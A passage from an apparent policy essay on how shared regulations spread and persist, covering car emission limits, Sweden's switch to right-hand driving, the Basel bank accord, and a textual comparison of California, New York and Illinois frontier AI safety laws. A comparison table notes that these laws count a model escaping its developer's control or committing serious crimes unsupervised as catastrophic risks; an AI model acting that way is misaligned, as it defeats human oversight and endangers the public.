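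Saikawa also tested whether countries respond to rival exporters. A country that dominates its export markets has less to fear from rivals, so Saikawa squared its share of each market's car imports and added up the squares. An exporter with half of two markets scores 0.5, and one with 5 percent of ten markets scores 0.025. Countries with low scores were more likely to adopt the limits, perhaps because catalytic converters helped their cars stand out. This result is harder to interpret than the first, since a country that exports hardly any cars also scores close to zero.

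Countries were more likely to adopt vehicle emission limits if they belonged to more environmental organizations and if more countries had already adopted the limits. Neither pollution from transport nor foreign aid predicted adoption. Saikawa interprets the effect of earlier adopters as emulation, though it could partly reflect catalytic converters becoming cheaper and more familiar.

Saikawa's interviews in China support the lobbying step of the theory. Chinese car makers sold almost entirely at home until the early 1990s. Later in the decade, firms that had the technology pressed the government to adopt the European limits, and firms that lacked it objected strongly. The government, which wanted cleaner air and a stronger car industry, adopted the limits in 2000.

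### Why cars give clearer results than spending

Exhaust limits are almost an ideal case for trading up, and Perkins and Neumayer chose them partly for that reason. A government can turn away cars that fail its limits, a second version of an engine is expensive because car makers need long production runs, and exporters are few enough and large enough to lobby. The results are therefore good evidence that trading up happens, but not that it is common.

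Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, used figures on what each US state spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 to see whether other states followed changes in California. They found "at best a minor role for California", and its immediate neighbours did not seem to use it as a guideline.

Spending is an imprecise measure of how strict a state's rules are. Under identical laws, spending will be higher in a state with ten oil refineries than in a state with one. Spending can fall after a state tightens its rules, if the dirtiest plant closes. The figures also generally cover only spending by a state's own industry. If Nevada copied California's exhaust limits, most of the cost would fall on car factories elsewhere, and Nevada's figure would barely change. California's car rules could therefore have spread to every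 state without the spread appearing in these data.

Most spending on pollution control also goes to cleaner factories rather than cleaner products, and trading up should have little effect on factories. The study is therefore evidence against a broad claim that California leads American environmental policy, but hardly evidence against the original claim about cars.

Perkins and Neumayer criticize earlier international studies on similar grounds, since investment in shops can't plausibly affect exhaust limits. A study that combines all trade or all rules may miss a real effect in one industry because nothing happened in many others. But researchers who look only at industries where they expect trading up will overestimate how often it occurs.

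### Changes that travel inside products

Firms can carry a rule abroad even if no other government copies it. Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026) measure this effect for a Japanese subsidy in *Global Policy Spillovers*, a University of Chicago working paper. The subsidy began in 2009 and paid buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 for choosing a car that beat a fuel-economy target for its weight.

Japanese companies sell some models in both Japan and the United States and others only in the United States. Before 2009, fuel economy in the American market followed similar trends for both groups. Afterwards, the models also sold in Japan improved by an additional 8.65 percent. Models from American companies, which sell very few cars in Japan, showed no such effect.

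This comparison handles the identification problem better than most. The two groups of models came from the same companies and were sold in the same country, so a rise in American petrol prices or a new American law would probably have affected both. If engineers used what they learned from the subsidized models to improve the others, the estimate would understate the effect on American cars.

The spillover was partial, since the improvement in Japan itself, estimated by the same method, was about 25 percent. It was larger for models that the company built mostly in one place and smaller for models that already differed between the two countries. This pattern is consistent with a company weighing the cost of separate versions, as the paint maker did earlier.

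Ito and colleagues estimate that most of the reduction in carbon dioxide took place in the United States, because Americans buy more of these cars and drive them much further. The total reduction was about five times Japan's own, or about four times after accounting for the responses of competing car models.

A count of adopted laws would miss all of this, because none of it required an American legislature to act. The study can't show whether the improvement would outlast the policy behind it, because Japan replaced the subsidy with a tax break in 2013 and still had the tax break in place when the data ended in 2019.

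### What adoption data leave out

Saikawa drops each country from the data once it adopts the limits, reasoning that no country has ever rescinded them. That is reasonable in a study of adoption, but it means a country that adopted in 1985 contributes nothing from 1986 onwards, the years that matter for persistence. Adding those years back would not help much. If no country repeals a rule, there are no repeals to compare with, so a statistical model can't show whether governments kept the limits because leaving was costly or because they liked clean air and catalytic converters had become cheap.

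The data on 24 countries have a similar gap. Across forty policies and four dates, the number of countries with a given policy fell only once, when the number with a rule on the energy efficiency of refrigerators went from one in 1980 to none in 1990. Because the surveys were ten years apart, they miss any rule that a government passed and repealed in between. The figures suggest that governments seldom abandon environmental rules, whether or not an international agreement binds them, but they don't show why.

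Researchers sometimes treat a law's persistence as evidence of its success. Shipan and Volden consider anti-smoking laws successful partly because cities so rarely repealed them, though bad laws can last too. They also cite health research showing that such laws reduce smoking, which is much better evidence.

The Ford School's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, a University of Michigan news item, mistakenly reported that anti-smoking policies "tend to be short-lived" where cities imitated larger ones. Shipan and Volden had found that the larger city's example had a short-lived effect on whether a smaller city adopted a law, not that the imitators' laws disappeared sooner.

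Perkins and Neumayer's data come closest to measuring amendment, because they grade the limits every year and so include changes after the first adoption. The EU introduced Euro 1 in 1992 and tightened it in 1996, 2000, 2005 and 2009. Most developing countries with limits had copied the European ones, and many tightened theirs too, usually some years after the EU. A widely shared rule therefore changed repeatedly, with one large market leading. The data contain no case in which the EU loosened its limits, so they don't show whether other countries would have followed.

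These studies also don't measure what a country would lose by leaving the common standard. A related study, *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology* (Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins, 2015), examined the flow of patents for exhaust-control technology between countries. The flow depended on how close two countries' limits were, rather than how strict the receiving country was. A country whose limits lag behind receives about 14 percent more patents when it moves up one Euro step. If new technology flows mainly between countries with similar rules, a country that departs from them in either direction may receive less of it. That would be a disadvantage of leaving, though patents are only a small part of what a government considers.

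### Studies of repeal

Gilardi (2016) calls adoption a natural focus for research on diffusion, but adds that researchers can study abandonment in the same way. The main example is *Failures* (Volden 2016), a study of American welfare policy from 1997 to 2002. A new federal programme had left the states to design their own ways of moving people from welfare into work, so many policies were new and some did badly.

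Volden studied pairs of states that had the same policy and found that when it failed in one state, the other became much more likely to abandon it. A policy counted as a failure if it did poorly at getting welfare recipients into jobs, cutting the number of recipients or reducing poverty. The second state was more likely to abandon the policy when the two states were ideologically similar and when it had a more professional legislature, meaning one whose members have more time, pay and staff. In the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, a University of Virginia news release, Volden makes the stronger claim that only states with highly professional legislatures learn from others' failures.

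The study is direct evidence that a policy can spread without becoming permanent. It also gives some reason for optimism about the frontier AI laws, since California, New York and Illinois all have fairly professional legislatures. But states could see within a year or two how many welfare recipients had found work, whereas the effect of a law against rare disasters can't be measured that quickly.

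Hwang (2021), in *An exploration of the diffusion of policy termination*, notes that most diffusion studies cover only adoption, and examines the repeal of state prevailing wage laws. These laws require contractors on public building projects to pay at least the usual local wage. *The Effect of Prevailing Wage Law Repeals and Enactments on Injuries* (2019) gives their history. Kansas passed the first in 1891, and by 1973 all but nine states had one. Nine states repealed theirs from 1979 through the Reagan presidency, Oklahoma's supreme court struck down that state's law in 1995, and five more states repealed theirs after 2010.

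A law that had spread to 41 states over eighty years lost more than a third of them in the next forty-five. The repeals came in waves, perhaps because states copied one another. But Republicans, many of whom had long opposed these laws, won control of more state legislatures after 2010, and these new majorities could have repealed the laws independently. The identification problem therefore applies to repeals as much as to adoptions.

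Thom (2021) studies tax breaks for film and television production, which several states adopted and later ended, and asks whether independent evaluations contributed to their ending. Thom describes policy termination as "understudied". States offered these tax breaks to attract productions from one another, but this competition evidently did not stop some of them from ending theirs.

In each of these cases, a state gains little from having the same welfare rules, construction wages or film subsidies as its neighbours, so it can leave without creating a mismatch for anyone. The cases therefore provide limited evidence about lock-in. To test whether the problems caused by a mismatch make rules last, researchers would need to compare repeals and amendments of rules that firms must follow across borders with those of rules that apply only within one state.

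## Histories of common rules under pressure

Until somebody makes that comparison, much of the evidence about changing cross-border rules comes from histories of single rules. The four histories here cover driving, banks, cars and hazardous technologies. In each, somebody pressed hard for change, which makes it easier to see who would have had to act and what held them back.

### Sweden changes sides

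Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, while their neighbours drove on the right. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, an account by Baldwin, an American highway official, dates the first bill to change sides to the 1920s. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent voted to stay on the left. Parliament nevertheless approved the change in 1963, by almost six to one, and the country switched at five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967.

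By then the mismatch mattered more. About 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish border in 1955, and officials expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. Accidents involving foreign drivers in Sweden and Swedish drivers abroad were rising faster than traffic. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so drivers sat next to the kerb and had a poor view when overtaking.

Delay had also made the switch more expensive. Officials put the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946, 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million in 1967. Inflation explains some of the rise, but Sweden also had far more vehicles and traffic signals to convert. The final bill was 628 million, according to an article on Pocket, which republished magazine stories. The government recovered nearly all of it through a special tax on vehicles. Bus companies, which had the most to convert, therefore had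 little reason to resist, and car owners paid directly only for new headlamps.

The long notice limited waste. Sweden needed 4,020 new buses, but operators would soon have replaced more than half of the old ones anyway, and only about 1,000 buses left service early. Road crews painted white markings for right-hand traffic next to the old yellow ones, and drivers followed the yellow lines until the day of the switch and the white ones afterwards. The planners did not let people practise beforehand, because in simulations drivers who tried the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes.

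No driver could have made this change alone, or even with half the country, so the critical mass was nearly the whole population. The government had to convince every driver that the others would be driving on the right at five o'clock. It could do so because one law bound every driver and because it could close the roads for the changeover, for five hours in most places and up to 28 in Stockholm.

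Sweden did not have to coordinate its switch with its neighbours, because they already drove on the right. Iceland made the same switch in 1968, and Okinawa switched to the left in 1978 to match the rest of Japan. All three were joining a common rule. Sweden's case would be more relevant to leaving a common rule if Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland had all had to change together.

Sweden probably wasn't locked in either. In 1955 most voters preferred driving on the left, and a government that keeps a popular rule isn't trapped by it. Two months after the switch, 57 percent of Swedes favoured it and 20 percent opposed it, though Baldwin suspects that some supporters were only accepting the inevitable. If the later opinion was more accurate, voters had underrated the change because they dreaded the disruption. That fits a model of switching costs better than one of excess inertia, in which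 everybody wants to move but doubts that the others will.

### Bank capital and the tax on interest

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank with $5 of capital for every $100 it has lent can survive losing 5 percent of its loans. More capital makes a bank safer but its lending more expensive, so a country that raises its capital requirement alone puts its banks at a disadvantage.

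Genschel and Plümper trace how governments got around this in the 1980s. After Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not pay its foreign creditors, central bankers who met at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel began to discuss a common standard. Swiss banks held capital equal to about 7 percent of their assets and French banks less than 2 percent, and in early 1986 participants admitted that agreement looked unlikely. Continental Illinois, one of the largest US banks, had collapsed in 1984. The US Federal Reserve faced a Congress that wanted safer rules and a bankers' association that promised to oppose any that applied only to American banks.

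In July 1986 the Federal Reserve turned to the Bank of England, whose regulatory system resembled its own. The two secretly negotiated a joint standard for bank capital and announced it in January 1987. Other central banks were furious, but the deal implied that foreign banks might have to meet the standard to keep operating in New York and London. Japan had seven of the world's ten largest banks, which profited from low capital requirements, but it was already in a trade dispute with Washington and did not want another quarrel. Once Japan had accepted a revised version, the remaining members of the Basel Committee could join or stay outside a standard that their banks would have to meet anyway. The committee adopted the Basel accord in July 1988.

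Nobody expected countries outside the group to adopt the accord voluntarily, since safety rules raise costs. But credit rating agencies began using the accord's ratio to judge banks' soundness, and banks with a low ratio had to pay more to borrow from other banks. Governments elsewhere then adopted the rules so that their banks could show official proof of compliance. By 1997, about 100 states followed the accord. A government that abandoned it would have made borrowing more expensive for its own banks, whatever it thought of the rules.

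In 1989 the European Community tried and failed to adopt a common tax on interest. It was about to let capital move freely between its members, and several governments feared that savers would shift their money to wherever interest was untaxed. In February the European Commission proposed a 15 percent withholding tax on interest in every member state. Britain and Luxembourg objected. Germany had just introduced its own withholding tax, but investors had moved record sums abroad in anticipation, and the government abolished it in April. The finance ministers dropped the common plan in May.

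Governments that then taxed interest on their own lost capital or collected less than they expected. Belgium cut its rate from 25 to 10 percent in 1990 to stop money leaving for Luxembourg. Germany tried again in 1993 at 30 percent and collected 11 billion marks instead of the expected 24 billion. Belgium and Germany revived the proposal for a common tax, but it failed again.

Both groups had about a dozen members and required unanimity. The Community had much stronger institutions than the Basel club, so institutional strength can't explain why the club succeeded. Genschel and Plümper attribute the difference to the businesses involved. Lending to companies takes expertise and a dense network of other banks, and no international bank could leave New York, London and Tokyo all at once, so three governments were enough to start. Taking deposits requires very little, so even if the whole Community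 had adopted a common tax, savers would have moved their money to Switzerland or the Channel Islands. In their diagram, bank capital is the converging case and the interest tax is the diverging one.

Governments did cooperate on tax after the 1990s, once they chose reporting over a common tax and a country with a very large market made staying out expensive. The Netherlands had argued for reporting in 1989. In 2003 EU governments agreed that most of them would report interest paid to one another's residents. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a tax on their American income unless they reported their American customers. More than 100 jurisdictions have since agreed to exchange data on bank accounts automatically.

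### Basel after 1988

Although the accord had spread widely, its members replaced it in 2004 and, after the financial crisis, replaced it again in 2010 with Basel III. They finished the last parts of Basel III between 2017 and 2019 and set January 2023 as the date for applying them.

Many governments missed the date. By the end of September 2025, around 80 percent of the 27 member jurisdictions had the new credit risk rules in force, but fewer than 40 percent had the new market risk rules, which cover losses from trading, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025). *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reported that only about a third of members had every revised standard in place, and that neither Turkey nor India had any of them in full effect. In March 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) said that about 75 percent of members had implemented the standards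 or would shortly do so.

The market risk rules lag partly because the large financial centres are each waiting to see what the others do. The EU and Britain both postponed parts of theirs to January 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. This resembles the example of the two regulators who each wait because neither is sure of the other, except that here the financial centres are delaying a rule they have already agreed on.

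The proposed American rules changed a great deal in the meantime. In 2023 regulators proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by 19 percent. In 2024, after fierce opposition, they reduced the increase to 9 percent (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). In March 2026 they proposed a package that would lower the requirements by 4.8 percent (Roland, *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, 2026). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had led the earlier effort, voted against it. Counting related changes, he estimated that the largest banks' capital would fall by close to 6 percent, or $60 billion (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). On 1 December the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress to expect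 a final vote before the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

The United States remains in the Basel accord under the new package. The accord sets minimums, American requirements add to them, and regulators present the package as their version of Basel III. The common method of measuring capital has survived for nearly four decades because lenders and rating agencies use it to compare banks, and an unusual method would cost a country's banks money. But each government is tempted to require a little less capital than the others. Coordination seems to preserve the form of the rule while competition makes it less strict. If the frontier AI laws went the same way, developers would still be publishing safety frameworks in twenty years, but regulators might expect less of them.

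### Whether a common rule spreads a common error

The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that harmonized bank rules can make the financial system more dangerous. When every country gives banks the same incentives, banks everywhere adopt similar strategies, so a mistake in the rules affects all their portfolios.

The 1988 Basel accord required banks to hold capital equal to 8 percent of their assets, but counted only part of the value of assets that regulators considered safe. A bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a company and $4 for a $100 home mortgage. Later rules counted only a fifth of the value of top-rated securities built out of mortgages, so $100 of those required $1.60. Banks could therefore hold less capital by replacing loans with these securities, and many banks in many countries did. In 2007 and 2008 the securities lost value everywhere at the same time.

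Suppose ten countries write their own rules, and each has a 10 percent chance of making a serious mistake, independently of the others. On average one country gets it wrong, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they share a rule that has the same 10 percent chance of a serious mistake, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten get it wrong is 10 percent. This matters a great deal in banking, where sound foreign banks can lend to a country in trouble. Sharing a rule also makes it harder for governments to learn, because they can't compare their results with those of a country that has a different rule.

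Romano would let countries depart from the accord if other members first reviewed the plan and then monitored its effects. Those members could disallow a departure that increased the danger to the system as a whole. Majone (2014), in *Policy Harmonization*, makes a broader case from the history of the European Union. Majone argues that a uniform policy is a sort of average that fits many of the people under it only roughly, and that competition between national approaches can uncover solutions no central authority would have thought of. Majone admits that Europe's main attempt at an alternative disappointed. After a 1979 court ruling, member states were supposed to recognize one another's product rules as equivalent to their own, but officials continued to prefer common rules.

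The main objection to Romano is that governments created the accord because separate rules were driving bank capital down. Banks would lobby for departures that saved them money, and the reviewers would come from governments with their own banks to protect. The accord also never prevented countries from setting stricter rules, though few did. Canada capped its banks' total borrowing on top of the accord's requirements, and none of them failed in 2008.

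It is also uncertain whether the rules caused the similarity. Top-rated securities that paid more than government bonds would have attracted banks under almost any capital rule, and banks subject to the same accord suffered very different losses. This is the identification problem again, because the banks shared both a rule and an incentive, and either could have caused the similarity.

Romano's argument is a strong warning about rules written with little evidence, which describes the frontier AI laws fairly well. But it concerns how far an error spreads, not how long it lasts, and the error in the mortgage weights was not permanent. The Basel members agreed on higher charges within a few years of the crisis, though governments have been slower to put the corrections into effect.

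### California's cars

California began to regulate car exhaust in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government. The National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources* describes how carmakers and federal officials then came to fear a different rule in every state. One official told senators in 1965 that "you would go out of your mind" designing engines for all of them. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards, but made an exception for any state that had adopted them before 30 March 1966, which only California had done. California must ask the federal government for a waiver each time it sets new standards, and the law allows refusal only on narrow grounds.

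Other states with dirty air wanted the cleaner cars. In 1977 Congress let them adopt California's standards, provided that theirs were identical and that carmakers had two years' notice. A 1990 amendment barred states from any action that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the Californian and the federal one.

This arrangement removes most of the coordination problem, because states don't have to switch standards together. Carmakers have to build the Californian car anyway, so another state that adopts the standard adds little to their costs. A state that changes its mind can return to the federal standard, which carmakers also build cars for. When California amends its standard, the states that copied it must amend theirs to match, because federal law doesn't let them set their own.

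The standards changed often. In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to make 2 percent of their sales there zero-emission by 1998, rising to 10 percent by 2003, and promised to review the programme every two years. Its regulators expected batteries to add about $1,350 to the price of an electric car by 2000, but that year they put the extra cost at about $20,000. They had already dropped the requirement for 1998 to 2002, and in exchange seven carmakers agreed to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide sooner than federal law could have required. By 2003 California had revised the mandate four times, according to the National Academies' *Light-Duty-Vehicle Emissions Standards*.

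The reviews thus worked in the sense that regulators acted on what they learned, but in 2000 the agency's own staff complained that the repeated revisions made it hard for companies to plan and had interfered with the growth of the market. The National Academies judged in the mid-2000s that the electric car mandate appeared to have failed. Carmakers now sell electric cars by the million, so that judgement came too early, and a jurisdiction that had abandoned the goal because of it would have made a mistake. The limits on petrol cars did better than anyone had expected, and they were the main reason the federal standards for 2004 were as strict as they were.

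The strongest pressure on the arrangement came from the federal government, which in 2019 withdrew California's authority over greenhouse gases from cars. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet a compromise standard anyway, and a new administration restored the state's authority in 2022. California then required 35 percent of new cars to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrids in model year 2026 and all of them by 2035. About a dozen other states adopted the rule.

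Some states that had adopted California's electric-car sales rule were already retreating before Congress acted. Virginia left at the end of 2024, and in spring 2025 Maryland postponed penalties and Vermont suspended enforcement, as carmakers warned that they could not sell enough electric cars to comply. In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions in which Congress cancelled the federal waivers for this rule and two truck rules. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused a fast procedure meant for a different kind of agency decision. Governor Newsom ordered work on a replacement.

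This time the companies did not side with California. The carmakers' main trade group had lobbied for the repeal. Four large truck makers, which had promised in 2023 to follow California's truck rules whatever happened in court, sued in August 2025 to be released from that promise. The change probably has two causes. Companies can meet an exhaust limit by improving an engine, but meeting a sales quota also depends on what customers will buy. And in 2019 carmakers could expect the next administration to restore the waiver, whereas the procedure Congress used in 2025 bars the agency from issuing substantially the same decision unless a new law authorizes it.

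Companies' support for a strict common rule therefore depended a good deal on whether they expected the rule to last. The states were free to leave at any time, and several did when the rule became burdensome. So many jurisdictions had stayed on one standard because a federal law allowed only two choices, and Congress removed that standard with another act. It could cancel the common rule for everyone at once because it had authority over all of them, as Sweden's government did when it moved the whole country to a common rule.

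### Nuclear power and synthetic biology

International rules on hazardous technologies have no such government above them. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that they tend to be weak, for reasons that change as a technology ages. At first nobody knows how dangerous or profitable it will be, and the few countries that have it don't want limits, so governments agree only on recommendations. Later, governments understand the technology better and more countries have it, which makes binding rules possible. But by then companies, public agencies and the early recommendations have grown up around it, so governments end up turning the recommendations into treaties without changing much of their content.

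Synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, illustrates the early stage. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, and members of the UN's biodiversity convention have adopted decisions that mostly repeat existing commitments. A handful of rich countries and China do most of the research. The United States has resisted international rules that would burden its companies, while countries with little research of their own want either a share of the benefits or protection from the risks.

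Nuclear power illustrates the later stage. In 1978 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding safety standards. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments quickly agreed on treaties about notifying neighbours of an accident and helping afterwards, and in 1994 they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Rabitz reads these treaties as more binding versions of rules and practices that already existed. The 1994 convention has weak provisions on reporting and review, and its article on closing unsafe reactors is vague. Disasters usually make institutions easier to change, so Rabitz takes the modest response to Chernobyl as a sign of lock-in.

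That inference treats two kinds of lock-in as one. A technology is locked in when replacing it would be very expensive, as it would be for a country that gets most of its electricity from reactors. A rule is locked in when governments would prefer a different one but can't change the text, because each depends on the others to move. A country can give up the technology and keep the rule, as Germany did when it closed its last reactors in 2023 without leaving the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Governments could also keep the technology and change the rule. Giving international inspectors the power to close unsafe plants would have required hardly any change to a sound reactor, so the cost of replacing reactors can't be what prevented governments from doing it.

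A simpler explanation is that many governments didn't want foreign inspectors. Rabitz cites the legal scholar Menno Kamminga, who attributes the regime's weakness to the nuclear industry's influence. A government that protects its industry or guards its sovereignty would refuse strong oversight even if every other government accepted it. Showing that the rule was locked in would take evidence that many governments wanted stronger provisions and gave them up because the old text was already there. Records of the negotiations might contain it. The synthetic biology case can't show lock-in, because its rules are still soft, and the claim that they will harden without improving is a prediction.

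Frontier safety frameworks also went from a voluntary promise to a legal duty, but within two years, too quickly for decades of entrenchment to be the cause. Lawmakers in a hurry also copy what is at hand, and the resulting law looks the same as one produced by entrenchment.

### Cases that nobody writes up

People write about Sweden's switch to driving on the right because it happened. A country that considered switching but dropped the idea after seeing the estimated cost leaves only a report in an archive. Histories also tend to cover rules that caused disputes. Suppose 100 common rules go out of date, and governments quietly amend 80 of them within a year or two. The other 20 lead to decades of argument, after which governments amend 10 and leave 10 unchanged. If histories cover only those 20, a reader would conclude that half of outdated rules stay in place, when the true share is one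 in ten.

Choosing cases by their outcome distorts explanations of change as well as estimates of how often it happens. A powerful government pushed for every successful switch described here, but studying only successes can't show whether powerful governments also pushed in cases that failed. If they did, their pushing explains less. Genschel and Plümper did better than most by comparing a success with a failure from the same field and period. Still, any two cases differ in many respects besides those being studied, and their failure became a partial success within a decade. Rabitz picked nuclear power and synthetic biology as typical cases of an old and a new technology, then compared each with an imagined world in which governments cooperated better. These cases illustrate the theory well but could hardly have refuted it.

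The models are also flexible enough to fit a history once its outcome is known. If the Basel members had refused to revise the accord after 2008, the rating agencies' reliance on it would have looked like an obvious case of lock-in. Because the members did revise it, the same history now looks like large financial centres leading and others following.

A fairer test would list all the rules that a group of jurisdictions shared in some year and record every later attempt to amend them, including those that failed in committee. The Basel Committee's dashboard does part of this. It tracks how far every member has got in adopting each standard, so readers can count the governments that did nothing as well as those that acted. It does not record whether any government would have preferred different rules.

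## What the texts of frontier AI laws show

The frontier AI laws are too new to have been amended much, and two of the three state laws are not yet in force. But the final texts and many of the drafts are public, so readers can see which clauses each state copied or changed and what its lawmakers gave up.

### Tracing copied wording

Researchers who look for copied passages among thousands of bills use a technique that biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. A program lines up two texts word by word, adding points for each match and subtracting points for each word that differs or appears in only one text. It keeps the pair of passages with the highest score, so it can find a copied paragraph inside two long bills even if somebody has edited it. John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp used this method in 2015 to trace parts of the American health care reform of 2010 to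 other bills.

The findings that open California's and New York's laws contain a nearly identical sentence. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature finds that AI could benefit "Californians and the California economy" through advances in medicine, "wildfire forecasting and prevention" and climate science. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes the same claim about New Yorkers, including the reference to wildfires. Of the 51 words in California's sentence, 48 appear in New York's in the same order. With 2 points for each matching word and minus 1 for each difference, the pair scores 91. Two unrelated sentences about AI might share only "has the potential to" and score 8. Each legislature also finds that its own state is leading the world in AI.

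Shared wording shows that two texts are related, but not that one came from the other. The California, New York and Illinois statutes all define a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". As CSIS notes, the threshold goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order, so Illinois's drafters could have taken it from California, New York or the order itself. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the threshold had become standard.

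Small variations and mistakes help show which text came from which. An earlier bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website also has the sentence about benefits, but it mentions generative AI and education where SB 53 mentions foundation models and wildfires. It then warns about AI that humans do not properly control, in words that SB 53 lacks. Its drafters probably worked from SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, another Illinois bill would have set up a public computing centre called "ILCompute", a name that resembles "CalCompute", the one chosen for California's planned centre.

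The best evidence that Illinois's drafters also used New York's text is a drafting mistake that appears in both acts. New York's act penalizes operating a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but it defines only frontier models and large frontier developers, not large frontier models. Illinois's act has the same penalty and also leaves the term undefined.

Copied wording is weak evidence of why lawmakers copied. The findings impose no duties, so no company saves money when they match, and the lawmakers who reused them were probably saving themselves work. They may have copied the duties for the same reason, or to give companies a single rule, or because they thought California had got it right. Comparing wording also misses ideas that have been reworded. The European Code of Practice uses the terms "systemic risks" and "serious incidents" where the states use "catastrophic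 risks" and "critical safety incidents", so a program would find little overlap between texts that set many of the same expectations for developers.

### One definition in three laws

The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a developer's safety framework must cover. The table compares the three enacted definitions with the one in the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, three months before California enacted SB 53.

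| | New York, June 2025 version | California, SB 53 | New York, amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | critical harm | catastrophic risk | catastrophic risk | catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | at least 100 | more than 50 | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| Or property damage | $1 billion | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
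| Expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| Serious crime by a model without human supervision | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| Model escapes its developer's or user's control | not covered | covered | covered | covered |

The three enacted definitions are almost identical word for word. The casualty threshold is particularly telling, because nothing in the science of AI risk favours 50 people over 100. An earlier analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft with a threshold of 100 deaths. California's lawmakers then lowered the number to 50, and New York's did the same after them. (Summaries often mention only deaths, but the enacted laws also count serious injuries.)

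All three definitions also exclude harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the first two exceptions among the changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". New York and Illinois thus adopted concessions that California had made to opponents of its own bill. Companies that win an exception in the first state to legislate may not have to win it again elsewhere.

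### What matches and what doesn't

The three laws also agree on who has to comply and on the main duties, but differ in several details.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | more than 10^26 operations | same | same |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the heaviest duties | more than $500 million | same | same |
| Published safety framework | ten required topics | same ten | same ten, from 2028 |
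| Published report on each new model | yes | yes | yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | yes | no | yes |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | no | every two years | every year |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | yes, from 2028 |
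| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | same as New York |

The Illinois act, as posted on the Illinois General Assembly's website, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Davis Wright Tremaine also gives 72 hours, but CSIS, whose comparison runs to June 2026, gives 15 days. CSIS may have relied on an earlier draft.

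Different reporting deadlines need not conflict. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, one person dies, and there is no further danger. The developer has three days to report this to New York and Illinois, ten days under the European Code and fifteen days in California. A developer that reports everywhere within three days meets every deadline, though it still has to send the report to the authorities in all four places. Different definitions of a frontier model would be more troublesome, since the developer could have to keep two sets of records.

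### New York's rewrite

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025), the bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power, whatever their revenue.

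Cooley reports that Governor Hochul signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amending act repeals the entire 2025 text and replaces it with a new one. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the new text keeps several of New York's own provisions.

New York may have done this so that companies would have one rule to follow. Or companies may have wanted a weaker law, and California's was available. The ban on risky releases and the largest fines would have disappeared in either case, so the clauses in which California was stricter are better evidence. New York's lawmakers added California's report on each new model, which their earlier versions lacked, as well as the risk of a model escaping control, and they lowered the casualty threshold. A company that wanted only a weaker law had no reason to ask for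 these changes. They suggest that New York wanted to match California, or that its drafters found it easiest to copy California's text almost whole.

But New York's law differs from California's in several ways. It has a much shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, and it requires a statement of ownership that California doesn't. It also leaves out California's protections for employees who report dangers, so matching California can't have been the only aim. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules under the act, such as new reporting requirements, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. If the New York department uses this power, the two states' requirements could diverge further without another vote in either legislature.

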